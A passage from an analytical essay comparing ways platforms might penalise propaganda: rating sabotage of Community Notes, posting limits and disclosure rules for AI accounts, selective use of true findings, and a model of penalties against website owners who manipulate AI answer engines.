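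Truong and colleagues tested this kind of sabotage by running X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. Even when every rater was honest, X's rule left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, it published none of them. X filters out raters who often disagree with the final decisions, but this many saboteurs changed those decisions, so the filter no longer detected them. The saboteurs didn't need to coordinate. Real raters may behave differently from simulated ones, and the researchers ran each combination of settings in this test only once.

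Coordinated attempts to sway ratings also happen on the real system. An account called Shadow of Ezra posted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy, and a note refuting the story appeared about three hours after it was proposed. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and the note disappeared within about a day, Columbia Journalism Review reports. Its researchers found at least 20 similar requests. They can't prove that the subscribers caused the note's removal, since other users were rating it at the same time.

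One possible defence is to give more weight to raters with a good record. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that X's basic formula gives all raters equal influence after adjusting for ideology, and they propose estimating each rater's quality as well. If quality were defined as agreeing with most other raters, the system would penalise people who were right when the majority was wrong.

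### Penalising how senders behave

A conduct penalty applies to behaviour such as running coordinated accounts, posting too often or hiding automation, so it can act against propaganda that agrees with its readers or isn't trying to change their beliefs. Russian campaigns now mostly try to change what people talk about, according to *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), which introduces research on fabricated stories about Volodymyr Zelensky.

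The best evidence on posting limits for AI accounts comes from a forum simulated by He and colleagues. The 80 AI accounts arguing against abortion had a clear effect when they posted in every round, a weaker effect when they posted in every fourth round, and almost none when they posted in every eighth. Forty accounts also had a detectable effect, but five or 20 did not.

These results are more encouraging than Digico's, where the AIs converted almost as many humans without a posting advantage as with one. Neither simulation establishes whether posting limits would protect real people. In both, an operator could also get round a per-account limit by creating more accounts, so a platform would have to limit accounts per operator too. Posting limits would have easily restricted the Russian campaign of 2016 because it relied so heavily on its busiest accounts, but future operators can spread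 their posts more evenly.

Catching hidden automation is harder. He and colleagues cite research in which people identified AI-written text only 50–52% of the time, about as well as guessing, and say that software is also unreliable, particularly on short texts. Platforms therefore have to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared timing or technical connections. X's removal of a network of 200,000 accounts suggests that this can work on a large scale, but also shows how large a network can grow before a platform acts.

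X's rules for AI note writers are an example of disclosure and earned limits. Each program needs an account with a verified email address and phone number, and X tells raters when an AI wrote a note. New programs must pass automatic checks on their first 50 notes before anyone rates their work. Of 65 accounts that started this process, 32 later submitted notes for rating. But the operators of these programs chose to register, which a covert propagandist wouldn't do.

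Conduct penalties can also miss propaganda or punish the wrong people. The volunteers in a "cyborg propaganda" campaign are real people posting from their own accounts, so there may be no fake accounts to find. Members of a trade union who all post about a strike on the same morning are coordinating and could be penalised for it, though most people would consider that legitimate. A single openly automated chatbot can persuade people one conversation at a time without breaking any rule about coordination or disclosure.

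### Misleading people with true findings

A propagandist who shares only true statements avoids a penalty for falsehood. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020), James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner modelled such a propagandist. Honest scientists compare two options, as in *Scientific Polarization*. Policymakers do no research, but hear from some of the scientists and from the propagandist, who passes on only the real studies that happen to favour the worse option. The policymakers could end up believing that option was better even while the scientists reached the right answer.

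Small studies help propagandists because they are more likely to give misleading results by chance. Suppose a new treatment works for 60% of patients and the old one works for 50%. If each trial of the new treatment has ten patients, about 17 in 100 trials will have fewer than five successes, making it look worse than the old one. With 100 patients per trial, only about two in 100 will have fewer than 50 successes. A company that wanted to discredit the new treatment could collect the small trials with misleading results and describe each one accurately.

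The burglary campaign could do the same. If burglary fell in 16 of the city's 20 districts and rose in the other four, the campaign could post the four increases and leave out the rest. A fact-checker who examined each post separately would find no errors. A Community Note could help by adding the missing districts without calling the post false. But it would need approval from both sides, and someone would still have to decide how much context a fair post should include.

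### When signs of manipulation are also signs of quality

Any penalty based on suspicious signs can also harm good content that has them. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, worked out how an answer engine, an AI assistant that cites the web pages it draws on, should account for this. Website owners rewrite their pages to get more citations. Some changes make a page more useful, some only make it look authoritative, and many, such as clear headings and prominent claims, can do either.

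In their model, every page has a level of quality and a level of manipulation. The engine is more likely to cite high-quality pages, and applies a penalty for each unit of manipulation. The platform wants fewer citations for manipulated pages without losing good ones. Its best penalty, simplified from their theorem, is:

best penalty = (B − C × ρ) / D, or zero if this is negative

B is how effectively a small penalty reduces citations of the targeted pages, and C is the cost of pushing down good pages by mistake. D reflects how quickly a stronger penalty stops being worthwhile. The correlation between manipulation and quality is ρ (rho), which is positive when better pages also show more signs of manipulation. With illustrative values of 0.3 for B, 0.5 for C and 1 for D, the results are:

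| Correlation between manipulation and quality | Best penalty |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 or more | 0 |

The platform should weaken its penalty as the signs of manipulation become more common on good pages, and drop it beyond a certain point. The theorem holds the other quantities fixed and applies only to fairly small penalties, so it doesn't prove that a platform should ignore severe manipulation.

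The same reasoning can extend to a recipient-conflict penalty if we treat content's distance from the recipient's beliefs as the suspicious sign. For the woman who thinks burglary is rising, more distant content tends to be more accurate, so the best penalty may be zero, while a stronger penalty makes sense for her better-informed neighbour, for whom more distant content tends to be less accurate.

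Xu and colleagues suggest rewarding good content as well as penalising manipulation. Their system gives a rewritten page credit for making facts from the original page easier to find, such as a pair of earphones' eight-hour battery life, but not for adding unsupported praise such as "industry-leading". In simulations with shopping questions and one of Google's Gemini models, removing suspicious pages cut the manipulators' citation score by 50%, but left it 51% below its level before any manipulation. The new system cut the score by only 14% and left it at about its original level. The reward didn't work without the penalty, because website owners then collected the credit and kept manipulating.

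This system would be a weak defence against propaganda, because it checks a page against its own earlier version. If the campaign's original page said burglaries had doubled, a rewrite that made the claim more prominent could earn credit. Checking claims against other websites also missed many false ones when the researchers let a manipulator create a page supporting its own inventions.

### The same posts under each penalty

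The table compares these penalties for the woman whose belief is at 7, although the evidence supports 2. The campaign uses 50 fake accounts, while the statistician and the mayor each use their own account.

| Post | Recipient-conflict penalty | Falsehood penalty | Community Notes | Conduct penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign, false: burglaries doubled (8) | Small | Large | Correction, if both sides approve it | Large, if the platform links the accounts |
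| Campaign, true but selective: burglary rose in four districts (8) | Small | None | Missing context, if both sides approve it | Large, if the platform links the accounts |
| Statistician, true: burglaries fell by a fifth (2) | Large | None | None, unless both sides approve a mistaken note | None |
| Mayor, false: burglary has almost disappeared (0) | Large | Moderate | Correction, if both sides approve it | None |

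The conduct penalty is the only one that strongly affects both of the campaign's posts, and applying it doesn't require anyone to establish the truth about burglary. It doesn't affect the mayor, who is misleading people openly from a single account.

The recipient-conflict penalty works best on the mayor's post. The woman's belief is wrong, but it makes her doubt a bigger error in the other direction as soon as she reads the post. A fact-checker would need the police records first, and a Community Note might take hours to appear or never get enough ratings. For a claim that nobody has checked yet, her own sense of what is plausible may be the only protection. A platform could build on that by asking her to wait for more evidence before she shares a surprising post, which would slow the spread of the mayor's claim without hiding the statistician's figures.
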